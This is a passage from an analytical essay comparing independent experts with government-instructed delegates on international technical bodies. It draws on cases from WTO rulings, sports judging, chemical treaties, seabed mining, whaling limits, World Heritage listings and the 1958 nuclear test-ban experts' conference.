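The most rigorous study design comes from trade law. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which reviewed rulings in trade disputes, assigned its members to cases at random. Whether a country's national heard its dispute therefore did not depend on the strength of its argument. Pauwelyn and Pelc (2025), in *Are WTO rulings biased?*, used this random assignment to study twenty-five years of the body's work and found no systematic national bias among its members overall.

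The exceptions were panel chairs, who showed signs of bias, and panels with a member from a country in the dispute, where dissents were significantly more likely. Pauwelyn and Pelc think that singling out an adjudicator makes that person more open to political pressure. This matters for treaty committees because they often put one member in charge of a draft, as the Human Rights Committee does, and a government that knows who that member is needs to persuade only that person.

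### Governments reviewing each other

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine each other's human rights records at the United Nations through instructed representatives. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that governments criticise their friends, but on safer subjects, and tend to save the issues that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy for their adversaries. Critics of the review often assume instead that governments attack their rivals and spare their friends.

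Suppose a country jails opposition leaders and also neglects schools for disabled children. A rival government might criticize the jailings, while an allied one criticizes the schools. Each criticism would be true, and the two governments would look equally strict in a simple count of criticisms. A delegate on a technical committee could similarly ask hard questions about a rival's pesticide and easy ones about an ally's without saying anything false.

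In *The United Nations Treaty Bodies and Universal Periodic Review*, Carraro (2017) compared how political behaviour affects the credibility of the two systems. She argued that it has only negative consequences in the treaty bodies, which are committees of experts, but some unexpected benefits in the review. Her doctoral thesis, *A double-edged sword*, found that the review succeeds in pressuring states, although people often see it as unfair to certain groups of states.

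This may be because the two systems are good for different things. *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (Carraro 2019), which compares how people involved perceive them, treats pressure on governments and an accurate overview of their conduct as separate goals. Pressure from another government can work even if its motives are selfish, because that government can offer or withhold something. Such leverage does not make the overview more accurate. A committee that has to find out whether a chemical persists in soil needs accuracy above all, which favours independent members even though the review by governments gets results.

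These findings don't measure how much more biased delegates are than experts, because experts on the Human Rights Committee vote on complaints that reach them, while delegates in the review choose what to talk about. A fair comparison would require both kinds of member to answer the same question. The landing system contest nearly met this condition, but nobody can compare its two stages without the panel members' individual votes.

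### Who picks the judges in winter sports

Sport comes closer to such a comparison for one feature of institutional design, how judges are chosen. It also has the advantage that several judges give numerical scores to the same performance. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges in both ski jumping and figure skating give higher scores to athletes from their own country. The two sports differ in who chooses the judges for major events. The table draws on the summary of these findings in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014).

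| | Ski jumping | Figure skating |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the Olympic judges | The international federation | National federations |
| Which judges they select | The least biased | The most biased |
| Bias in less important contests | Smaller | Larger |
| How the rest of the panel responds to an athlete with a compatriot judge | Slightly lower scores | Higher scores on average |
| Overall effect of a compatriot judge | None | An advantage |

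National skating federations behave much like a government choosing its most favourable expert. The choice also affects judges not yet selected. An ambitious ski jumping judge has reason to look impartial at small competitions, while an ambitious skating judge has reason to look loyal. Zitzewitz suspects that pressure from their federations makes some skating judges more biased than they would like to be.

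In ski jumping, when a judge gave extra points to an athlete from the same country, the other four members of the panel lowered their scores just enough to cancel them. This supports Carraro's argument that a group can be more independent than its members. But the correction works only if colleagues can guess which way a member leans. If they guessed wrong, an athlete whose compatriot judged honestly would unfairly lose points.

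In skating, most of the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel came from the other judges' scores. Skaters also benefited when a compatriot judged a different event, which is consistent with judges trading votes across events. These results suggest that experts can trade votes, as the governments that elect them do, if their careers depend on national bodies.

Two sports are too few to prove that the selection method caused all of this, since skating is also judged more subjectively than ski jumping and each sport has its own culture. Even so, the judges' behaviour at smaller competitions is hard to explain without the selection method, because in each sport their bias changed in the direction that would help their chances of selection.

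International selection does not remove bias either. Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher found in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias* that ski jumping judges at World Cup events favoured jumpers from their own country and from culturally similar ones. Science Norway reported on a study in which the bias for one country reached 0.22 points. Judges' scores for the same jump typically vary by about 0.3 points, so a 0.22-point bias is large for one judge, though it shrinks when a panel averages its scores.

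Skating also provides a rare test of secret scoring. After a judging scandal in 2002, the sport's international union stopped revealing which judge gave which score. It argued that secrecy would let judges break a corrupt bargain without the other side finding out. Zitzewitz found that national bias instead grew by about 20 per cent. The union changed the scoring system and the size of the panels in the same period, so anonymity may not explain the whole increase.

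This result seems to conflict with the trade rulings, where bias appeared among the most prominent members, but a difference in audience could explain both. A chair in a trade dispute stands out to the governments involved, which may want a favourable ruling. Published skating scores also reached spectators, journalists and statisticians, who had no reason to want one country to win and could expose a judge who favoured it. Hiding the scores removed that scrutiny, but the judges still had the same federations to please.

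### From votes to measurements

The size of the bias in these studies of courts, rights committees and sports panels is a poor guide to its size on a chemicals committee or an aviation panel. A court case has a named winner and loser, whereas a scientific finding may affect dozens of countries a little. Legal texts also leave room for honest disagreement that a good soil test does not.

The conditions under which bias appears are more likely to carry over to technical committees. On the Human Rights Committee, members' backgrounds made little difference except where a group of governments had a strong common interest. According to Zitzewitz, ski jumping and skating judges varied their bias with the stakes, the scrutiny and the subjectivity of what they were scoring. A technical committee should be least prone to bias when it reads a measuring instrument, and more prone when it has to choose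 between models or extrapolate from limited data. Some technical questions require that kind of judgment, and giving the answer as a precise number can make it look more objective than it is.

A direct study of a scientific committee could use the same method as the court studies. Researchers would need each member's estimates for many substances, made before discussion began, and a list of the countries that produced or exported each substance. They could then test whether members from those countries gave more favourable estimates than their colleagues. Estimates would provide more information than votes because they show how far apart members are. Comparing the estimates with later measurements could also reveal a bias shared by the whole committee, which comparisons between colleagues cannot detect.

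Numerical estimates offer protection that yes-or-no votes lack, because a committee can adopt the median, the middle estimate when all are listed in order. Suppose seven members honestly estimate a chemical's half-life in soil at 150, 170, 185, 190, 200, 210 and 230 days. The average is 191 and the median is 190, so the chemical counts as persistent under the Stockholm Convention's 180-day test by either measure.

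Suppose the first member, whose country exports the chemical, reports 60 days instead of 150. The average falls to 178 and the chemical escapes, but the median stays at 190. If the member who believed 200 reported 60 instead, the median would fall only to 185. Under this rule, one member gains little by exaggerating, however extreme the number. The protection fails if several members exaggerate in the same direction. If the four with the lowest estimates all reported 60 days, the median would also be 60.

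## When independent advice reaches government delegates

Using the median stops one member from moving a committee's estimate very far, but the estimate then goes to government delegates, who openly follow instructions. A delegate from an exporting country can accept everything in the experts' report and still refuse to act on it, so the delegate does not need to argue that a chemical breaks down quickly.

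### Voting rules and defaults

The effect of one government's refusal depends partly on how many governments must agree (the voting rule) and partly on whether the recommendation stands or falls if too few agree (the default rule). Suppose a council of 36 governments receives a recommendation, none of them abstains, and each decides independently with the same chance of opposing it. The table shows the chance that the recommendation survives.

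| Each government's chance of opposing | Consensus needed to accept | Majority (19 votes) needed to accept | Two-thirds (24 votes) needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 40% | almost 0 | 85% | almost 100% |
| 60% | almost 0 | 8% | 74% |

If p is the chance that a given government objects, the chance of consensus is (1 − p)³⁶. For the other two rules, each figure is the sum of the chances of every vote split that would pass the recommendation.

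When each government has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, the council has three or four opponents on average, who can nearly always prevent consensus but almost never win a vote. A recommendation that most governments dislike still survives about three times in four if rejecting it takes a two-thirds majority. Real governments often object in groups because they share an industry or an ally, which makes complete agreement somewhat more likely than the table shows. Consensus also becomes harder as membership grows. If each of 167 governments has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, there is only a 19 per cent chance that none will.

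### Chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has 167 parties and requires consensus to add a chemical to its list. Exporters need the importing country's informed consent before they ship a listed chemical, but listing does not ban it. A Chemical Review Committee of 31 government-designated experts recommends a listing when countries in at least two regions have restricted the chemical on grounds that meet the treaty's criteria.

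The committee first recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, in 2006, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. Chrysotile fibres cause cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. That year, the conference of governments agreed that chrysotile met the criteria but did not agree to list it.

The objectors have changed over time. In 2011 a UN spokesman named five governments that had declared problems with the listing (Insurance Journal, 2011). The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* named seven at the next conference, in 2013, and Chemistry World named six in 2017.

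| Conference | Governments named as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |

Canada disappears from these lists after 2011, the year its last asbestos mines stopped producing. The medical evidence had not suddenly changed, so Canada's position apparently followed the change in its interest, as one would expect from instructed delegates. Its departure did not help the listing, because one remaining objector was enough to block it.

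The 2025 conference did not list chrysotile, nineteen years after governments accepted that it qualified. Six parties opposed the listing, and governments put chrysotile on the agenda of their next meeting, according to the *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations. *The Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm (BRS) Conventions' Conferences of the Parties*, by the Indian environmental group Toxics Link, mentions Indian reservations about chrysotile and other substances.

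The 2025 conference considered ten chemicals and formulations and listed two. In several of the other cases, governments disputed the experts' finding. Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala and Iran disagreed that the pesticide iprodione met the criteria, and Russia took the same position on chlorpyrifos, another pesticide. Because listing requires consensus, a government can block it with a commercial objection as easily as a scientific one. But a scientific objection sounds better than an appeal to export earnings, and it may also be sincere.

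A blocked listing can still go through, but it may take years. One of the two products that governments listed in 2025 was a concentrated form of the pesticide fenthion. They had agreed in 2015 that it met the criteria.

In 2023, supporters of stronger controls tried to get around the consensus rule by proposing a new annex for chemicals that the conference had failed to list. The consent procedure would have covered these chemicals among countries that ratified the change. Amending the treaty takes only three-fourths of the votes, so in one sense it is easier than adding a chemical to the existing list. The proposal narrowly missed that majority.

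Kazakhstan, which had repeatedly objected to listing chrysotile, proposed a different change in 2025. It would have let the conference treat an item as concluded and take it off the agenda if the item was still unfinished after three ordinary meetings. A government could then have blocked an item permanently by objecting at three meetings. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

### Endosulfan and chlorpyrifos

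The Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, allows voting at both stages. Its review committee must first try for consensus, but if that fails, it can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 31 members vote, adoption takes 21 votes, so 11 members are needed to block a recommendation, rather than the one who could block it under a consensus rule.

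The committee used its power to vote in the case of endosulfan, an insecticide for cotton, tea and many other crops. India was the largest producer, and the member it had designated opposed the proposal. Between 2008 and 2010 the committee voted more than once to advance the proposal, and it finally recommended a ban with exemptions. Because it could vote, the committee did not have to find out whether the Indian member was following orders or honestly disagreed.

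National interests re-entered the process when the recommendation reached governments. In April 2011 the conference listed endosulfan for elimination, but with time-limited exemptions for particular combinations of crops and pests. India could keep using the pesticide for those purposes while it looked for alternatives. The conference could also have voted, since the treaty lets three-fourths of the parties present and voting add a chemical if they cannot reach consensus. This gives an opponent good reason to negotiate for exemptions, because it might be outvoted if it simply refuses.

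The Rotterdam Convention's conference failed to reach consensus on endosulfan in 2008. It listed the pesticide in June 2011, two months after the Stockholm decision, when an objector had much less to protect. The same meeting again failed to list chrysotile, which no other global treaty had banned.

Chlorpyrifos is a closer comparison, because the conferences of both treaties considered it during the same two weeks in 2025. Under the Stockholm Convention, governments agreed to eliminate its production and use, with a long list of exemptions. Under the Rotterdam Convention, they could not even agree to share information when it is traded. IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible* quotes the Bulletin's remark that some found this "especially galling".

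The possibility of a vote under the Stockholm Convention probably explains part of the difference. Exemptions also matter because they let a government accept a ban in principle and keep the uses it cares about, whereas a Rotterdam listing includes no equivalent concession. The two treaties also have different members, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the voting rule.

Governments can ask for exemptions even after a decision. In 2023 they banned UV-328, an ultraviolet filter for plastics. Two years later they reopened the listing to allow the chemical in sealant tape and adhesives for aircraft. They had never done this before, and many delegates insisted that it must not become a precedent.

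### Mining plans at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its rules make it hard for states to overrule experts who recommend approving a mining plan. States nominate the members of its Legal and Technical Commission, and a Council of 36 states elects them. The Commission reviews each plan that a company or government submits. If it recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the Council members present and voting reject it. At ICAO, by contrast, two-thirds of the Council must vote for a standard to adopt it.

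Rejecting a plan takes more than a two-thirds vote. A majority in each of the Council's four chambers must also oppose it. Three of the chambers have only four members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. Two governments in one of these chambers can therefore save a plan that the other 34 want to reject. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

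These rules date from a 1994 agreement that revised the mining part of the law of the sea treaty. The original 1982 text favoured applicants even more. Once an objection had gone through conciliation, the Council could reject a plan that the Commission had recommended only by consensus, not counting the states behind the application.

The Commission's experts can do much more to help an applicant than to stop one. If the Commission recommends against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan under its ordinary voting rules.

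Environmental groups, legal scholars and some governments argue that this gives too much power to a small body that does most of its work in closed meetings. The Commission had 41 members in the term that began in 2023, and it can decide by simple majority if it cannot reach consensus. In principle, 21 experts and two governments could be enough to approve a mine. The Commission also sees confidential data that applicants do not share with the whole Council, so governments that might want to overrule it know less about the plan.

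By 2024 the Council had approved about thirty plans for exploration on the Commission's advice and had rejected none. That record is consistent with the criticism but does not prove it. Many Council members sponsor exploration or have no objection to it, so the Council might have approved the same plans under a simple majority rule. A plan for commercial mining would be a harder test of the criticism.

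Defenders of the rule can point out that an applicant spends years and large sums on surveys, and that without some protection a rival government could refuse a plan that meets every written requirement. This argument is strong when the Commission is checking whether an applicant has the money and equipment it claims, but weaker when the experts have to judge how much damage to deep-sea life is acceptable, because measurements alone cannot settle that question.

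### Lowering the whaling limit

The International Whaling Commission is the closest of these cases to tightening a compute threshold, because it had to lower a limit that governments had already agreed. From the late 1940s the Commission, whose members are governments, capped the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales.

Scientists designated by member governments gave the Commission its early scientific advice, and they adjusted it to what they thought governments would accept. In 1954 they thought that a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable, but they recommended 14,500 for 1955/56 because they expected governments to refuse a larger immediate cut. Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, calls this playing politics. Governments had influenced the advice without giving instructions,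 because the scientists anticipated their response. The governments still set the limit at 15,000 for that season.

In 1960 the Commission agreed to appoint three specialists in population dynamics from countries that did not hunt whales with factory ships in the Antarctic. It declared that it would bring the limit into line with their findings by 31 July 1964. Japan supported the plan only in principle and, as later became clear, did not want to commit itself to the advice in advance. The resolution deliberately did not require the three to report through the existing Scientific Committee.

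The members of this Committee of Three were Douglas Chapman of the United States, Radway Allen of New Zealand and Sidney Holt himself. Holt was British, and Britain was still whaling in the Antarctic, but he was acceptable because he worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. His account is detailed and often critical of his fellow scientists, though he had an obvious stake in the committee's reputation.

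The Commission did not complete the appointments until March 1961. The whaling countries then failed to authorise a budget of £8,000 in time for a planned meeting, which delayed the project by at least another year.

By the summer of 1963 the committee had concluded that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. It estimated that fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units. That catch would only keep the population stable, so the limit had to be lower for the population to recover. The committee could not yet estimate a sustainable catch of sei whales.

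When governments met in 1963, the limit was 15,000 units. They considered 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000, and adopted the 10,000 that Japan and the Soviet Union had proposed. According to Holt, many of the commissioners who voted for 10,000 wanted 4,000. Changing the limit required three-fourths of the votes, and any government that formally objected was exempt from the change. These commissioners expected at least three whaling countries to object to a limit of 4,000, which would have brought back the default of 15,000.

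Their choice can be put as a simple calculation. Let q be the chance that the whaling countries object to a limit of 4,000. The expected limit after voting for 4,000 is then:

4,000 × (1 − q) + 15,000 × q

This equals 10,000 when q is 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A commissioner who wanted the lowest expected limit would have voted for 10,000 if they thought objections were more likely than that.

The compromise probably saved few whales in its first season. The fleets caught only 8,429 units in 1963/64, although most worked almost to the end of the season. They could not find enough whales to reach 10,000, let alone 15,000.

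A small change in wording also removed the default limit. The old rule had set a limit of 15,000 units for 1962/63 "or in any subsequent season". The text in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties shows that the amendment replaced this with 10,000 units for 1963/64 only. When the next meeting failed to agree on a limit, no earlier one remained in force.

That meeting took place in June 1964, a month before the deadline. The United States and Australia proposed 4,000 units, falling to 2,000 over three seasons. The four whaling countries opposed this and had enough votes to block it. Japan and the Soviet Union proposed 8,500, which also failed. The four whaling countries then voluntarily limited themselves to 8,000, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics No. LVI* (1965).

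In 1965 the scientists advised a limit of no more than 2,500 units for the coming season. Governments unanimously adopted 4,500. *The New Whaling Agreements*, a report that year in the conservation journal *Oryx*, described this figure as a compromise. The governments also promised further cuts to bring the 1967/68 catch below what the fin and sei whales together could sustain. The chairman of the Scientific Committee, Johan Ruud of Norway, resigned because the Commission kept ignoring the committee's advice.

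| Season | Scientists' estimate of the sustainable catch, or advice, in units | Limit adopted | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963/64 | 2,500 for fin whales | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | 2,500 for fin whales | None; voluntary limit of 8,000 | Below the voluntary limit |
| 1965/66 | No more than 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,089 |
| 1966/67 | 3,000–3,500 for fin and sei whales | 3,500 | 3,511 |
| 1967/68 | 3,100–3,600 for fin and sei whales | 3,200 | 2,804 |

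The estimates rose after 1965 because they now included sei whales, not because fin whales had recovered. The Commission set a limit within the estimated range in 1966 and one nearer the lower end in 1967, two to three years later than it had promised. By then, whalers had turned heavily to sei whales. They killed about 20,000 in 1964/65, roughly a third of the Antarctic stock, according to *The New Whaling Agreements*.

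The right to object weakened protection for individual species too. In 1964 the Commission closed the last Antarctic waters open to blue whaling. Japan, Norway, Britain and the Soviet Union objected, so the ban did not bind the countries most able to hunt blue whales there. They withdrew their objections after the Commission adopted a wider ban in 1965.

The Committee of Three's independence gave the non-whaling countries a figure they could defend, and they used it to reject weak proposals in 1964. But the industry's decline may have contributed as much to lowering the limit. The number of Antarctic expeditions fell from 21 in 1961/62 to eight in 1967/68, and a government gives up less by accepting a lower quota when its ships can no longer fill the old one. Holt adds that the scientists' estimates later proved much too optimistic, so even following their advice promptly might not have been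 enough.

### World Heritage decisions

Most of these disputes are about governments that refuse to restrict something. In disputes over UNESCO's World Heritage List, a government wants a site listed and experts advise against it. Two outside organisations, one for cultural sites and one for natural sites, assess each nomination. The World Heritage Committee, made up of 21 states, then decides.

The experts can advise the Committee to list a site, refer it back for more information, defer it for a major revision, or refuse it. A refusal normally prevents the country from nominating that site again. *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making* (Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues, 2016) compares the experts' advice with the Committee's decisions on 290 nominations between 2003 and 2012.

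| Experts' advice | Nominations | Committee followed it | Committee was more favourable | Committee was less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 159 | 154 | — | 5 |
| Refer | 31 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Defer | 80 | 27 | 52 | 1 |
| Refuse | 20 | 8 | 12 | — |
| Total | 290 | 194 | 89 | 7 |

The Committee followed the experts' advice in two-thirds of cases. It almost always agreed when they recommended listing a site. But for the 131 sites where they recommended anything else, it gave the country a better result than they had recommended 68 per cent of the time, and it listed 59 of those sites immediately.

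Some of these changes may have corrected the experts' mistakes, but correction alone would probably have produced more than seven decisions in the other direction. It also should not favour countries where tourism makes up a larger share of exports, yet Bertacchini and colleagues found that these countries were more likely to get an upgrade, even after allowing for the experts' advice.

Larger national delegations also tended to get better results, possibly because more diplomats can do more lobbying. It is unclear which causes which, since countries know the advice beforehand and may send more people when they expect a good result. A seat on the Committee raised the chance of an upgrade by about 15 percentage points, but the evidence for this was weak, and weaker still in some versions of the analysis. National income and population made no clear difference.

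Cultural sites were about 30 percentage points more likely than natural ones to get an upgrade. Bertacchini and colleagues attribute this to the looser criteria for cultural value, which leave more room for political pressure. Similarly, winter sports judges showed more bias in the sport with more subjective scoring.

An analysis of what delegates said in meetings found that they were more likely to support a listing if their country usually voted with the nominating country in the UN General Assembly. Former colonial powers tended to support their former colonies' sites. Sharing a region or a similar language did not make support more likely, possibly because neighbours compete to list similar places.

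The Committee's rules require a two-thirds majority, but it nearly always decides by consensus. The Rotterdam conference also works by consensus, where the result is usually inaction. The outcomes differ because the governments that would have to object have different incentives. A chemical listing threatens identifiable exporters, whose governments object. Listing a doubtful heritage site mainly lowers the value of a shared list, so a delegate who opposes it annoys another government and gains little. Norway, Switzerland and Estonia often defended the experts' advice anyway.

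### Pressure on the experts

The rule for the final decision also affects how much a government gains by influencing its expert. A government that can veto a listing has little reason to pressure its expert beforehand. This may have protected the Rotterdam committee from such pressure, and it kept recommending listings that governments then blocked. During the 2025 debate on reform, some delegates said that the committee was doing its job and that the problem arose at the conference.

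At the Seabed Authority, by contrast, a government that wants a mining plan approved needs a majority of the Commission far more than it needs allies on the Council, so the choice of experts matters more. A technical body with stronger powers therefore needs stricter rules on selecting experts, handling their private interests and publishing its reasons.

| Body | How many governments can stop a positive recommendation? | What happens without a decision? |
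|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam conference | One of 167 | The chemical stays off the list |
| Stockholm conference | 47 of 186, if all vote | The chemical stays off the list |
| Seabed Authority Council | At least 24 of 36, if all vote, with a majority in every chamber | The plan goes through |

Governments can also weaken the expert stage by leaving its seats empty. In 2025 the Central and Eastern European countries could not agree on their nominees for the chemical committees, and too few delegations were present for the conferences to vote on the matter. The conferences elected new members only from the other regions.

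## Why governments sometimes insist on instructed delegates

When a few governments block a recommendation year after year, as they did with chrysotile, the experts' work has little effect. One answer is to put governments' own delegates on the technical body. Supporters could argue that such delegates can commit their state, bring its data, reveal early what it will not accept, and answer to an elected government.

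### Four claims for instruction

Independent experts can design an inspection system, but they cannot promise that any country will let the inspectors in. A delegate with instructions can at least say whether the government is willing, though a parliament may still reject the result. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the talks on banning nuclear tests, seriously doubt that the US Senate would have ratified the full ban that the United States proposed in 1962 and 1963. A divided government is also slow to commit itself. In 1959 a working group of Eastern and Western scientists accepted nearly all the American proposals, but another month and a half passed before the American ambassador could accept its report as technically correct.

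Governments also hold much of the evidence that technical bodies need, especially on weapons, but a state can hand over test results without getting a vote on what they mean, and a delegate with orders can just as easily withhold them. In April 1962 eight countries in the test ban talks, including Sweden and India, suggested that national stations supply the data and that a commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, assess it and report suspicious events. Each government would then decide how to respond. The eight deliberately left it unclear whether a country had to admit inspectors, so the United States and the Soviet Union read the plan in opposite ways. They would still have disagreed about access, even though independent assessment would have removed the argument about bias.

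Instructed delegates can warn a committee early about their governments' objections, which can save it from designing something no government will accept. But its members may then stop reporting what they think the evidence shows, as the whaling scientists of the 1950s did when they recommended a catch they expected governments to accept. To avoid this, delegates could state their governments' limits openly at a separate meeting, and the committee could publish its estimate unchanged.

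The hardest argument to answer is that elected governments are accountable to voters. Many technical questions include a choice about how much risk to accept, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly but not a panel of scientists. The best reply is that governments already make the final choice in the deciding body. If their delegates also write the technical report, voters cannot tell whether a minister followed the evidence or shaped it. The argument also does not apply to unelected governments. Even so, it shows a limit on experts' authority, as the United States discovered in 1958.

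### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how an international system could detect secret nuclear tests. President Eisenhower had proposed it because he wanted scientists to agree on monitoring before diplomats negotiated a ban. The experts formed two panels, one from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the other from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

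The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted the Western panel to keep out of politics. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling the American experts that their mission was purely technical and that Washington would decide whether a given system was good enough. The department wanted the other Western countries to send people who would serve "as individual experts and not as government representatives".

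The American and British delegations did have a few orders. The Americans had to insist on a "worldwide" system so that it would cover China, whose government the United States did not recognise, but they could not mention China by name. The British government urged its scientists, who held official posts, to do all they could to help reach an agreement.

The administration balanced the opinions of the three American members instead of giving them a position to defend. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent of a test ban, another member as a moderate supporter, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, as "neutral". Jacobson and Stein take this as a sign that officials expected personal views to affect the scientists' conclusions, and point out that government instructions can reduce that effect. This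 is a good argument for instruction, because an expert without orders still has political opinions, which other governments may find harder to identify than a delegate's official position. The balance was also fragile, since Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference.

The Soviet panel included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, as a full member. He did not speak in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was crucial in deciding the Eastern position. Scoville, who advised the Western side, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviets held up one conclusion for several weeks, apparently while they waited for instructions. The West wanted aircraft to collect radioactive debris, but the Soviets feared that the flights would also gather intelligence. They eventually accepted occasional flights over a country's territory in its own planes, with foreign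 observers on board. This was the only wording that the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

Evidence could still change the Soviet position. When the Soviets overestimated the distance at which sound waves would reveal an explosion, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests. The Soviets then accepted much shorter distances.

But the scientists' links to their governments did not make them share data freely, and neither side would reveal how well its own detection network worked. The Soviet chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, once tried to strengthen an argument by listing 32 American explosions that he said his country had detected in the Pacific. The Americans had planned 32, but only 30 had gone off. The Western scientists concluded that his list came from another source, and Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet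 ships may have been listening to American radio traffic.

### How many monitoring posts?

Underground tests were the hardest to police because only seismic waves reveal them from a distance, and small earthquakes produce similar signals. The experts therefore had to choose the size, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), of the smallest explosion the system should reliably identify.

| Proposal | Monitoring posts | Performance underground |
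|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By Western estimates, identifies 5% of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50% of 5 kilotons and 90% of 20 kilotons |
| First Western calculation | About 650 | Identifies 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| Agreed system | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Recognises about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton one |

Nobody in Washington had told the Western panel how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate. That limit depended on what an enemy could learn from a small secret test, so setting it required military and political judgement as well as scientific judgement. Fisk suggested a report that described all three systems, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would consider only a single recommendation. Fisk then tried to find out whether Washington considered the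 third system an acceptable risk, but could not get an answer. The two sides agreed on that system anyway on 11 August, and for the next three years diplomats treated the number of posts in it as fixed.

The Soviet Union had conceded a good deal. The plan implied 15 to 20 posts on its territory, each with at least 30 staff, and allowed inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events. Scoville counts the posts, the inspections and the aircraft flights as three political concessions. Scientists acting only for themselves could have recommended the same measures, but their agreement would have been much weaker evidence of what Moscow might accept.

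The agreement left some of the hardest questions open. Fedorov suggested that one or two foreigners at each post would be enough, but the Western scientists refused to discuss the issue because they considered it political. The diplomats were still arguing about staffing the following year.

### Why the agreement came under strain

The estimates for underground explosions relied on a single American test, Rainier, in September 1957. After collecting more seismic data from underground tests in October 1958, American scientists concluded that earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size were about twice as common as the conference had assumed, and that the main method of telling the two apart worked less well than it had assumed. With the same number of posts, the system's threshold would rise from about five kilotons to about 20. When the United States presented these results in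 January 1959, Tsarapkin accused it of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams.

Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to discuss the new data. According to Barth, every scientist's position now matched his nationality. The two delegations even disagreed about the basic relationship between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, M:

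American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The Soviets had left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes. The formulas give these results:

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The two sides nearly agreed about large explosions but not about small ones, which were the easiest to hide. The American formula gave about 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

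Barth found no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Scientists can therefore divide along national lines without being ordered to. But the American experts' agreement with each other is hard to explain by their politics alone, because they disagreed about a test ban. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, defended a new theory that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. This made a ban much harder to monitor, and Bethe had argued the opposite in 1958. The evidence he accepted went against his own hopes, but it did not go against his government's position in the talks.

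Jacobson and Stein suspect that hopes for a more orderly world made some American scientific advisers too optimistic about monitoring in 1958. Instructions might have restrained them, but Washington could not easily have written any, because the State Department favoured negotiating a ban while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one as a separate measure. The panel most needed Washington to decide how much risk was acceptable. The scientists could then have worked out how many monitoring posts were necessary, and recalculated the number when the new data arrived.

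Calling a meeting technical did not ensure that governments agreed on what to discuss. In November 1958, a second East–West conference of experts met to discuss ways of preventing surprise attacks. The Americans wanted to discuss methods of monitoring missiles and aircraft, while the Soviets wanted to discuss reducing forces in Europe. The conference broke up after six weeks without any concrete result.

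### Governments take the seats

Several permanent UN bodies have had to make the same choice between experts and delegates. In 1946 a preparatory commission under Eleanor Roosevelt discussed who should sit on the future UN Commission on Human Rights. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Commission on Human Rights of the Social and Economic Council Summary Record*, K. C. Neogy, an Indian member, argued that the new commission should not consist of government representatives too, because governments elected the Economic and Social Council and its members already represented them. He said governments could suggest names, but the Council should be free to appoint whoever could help it most.

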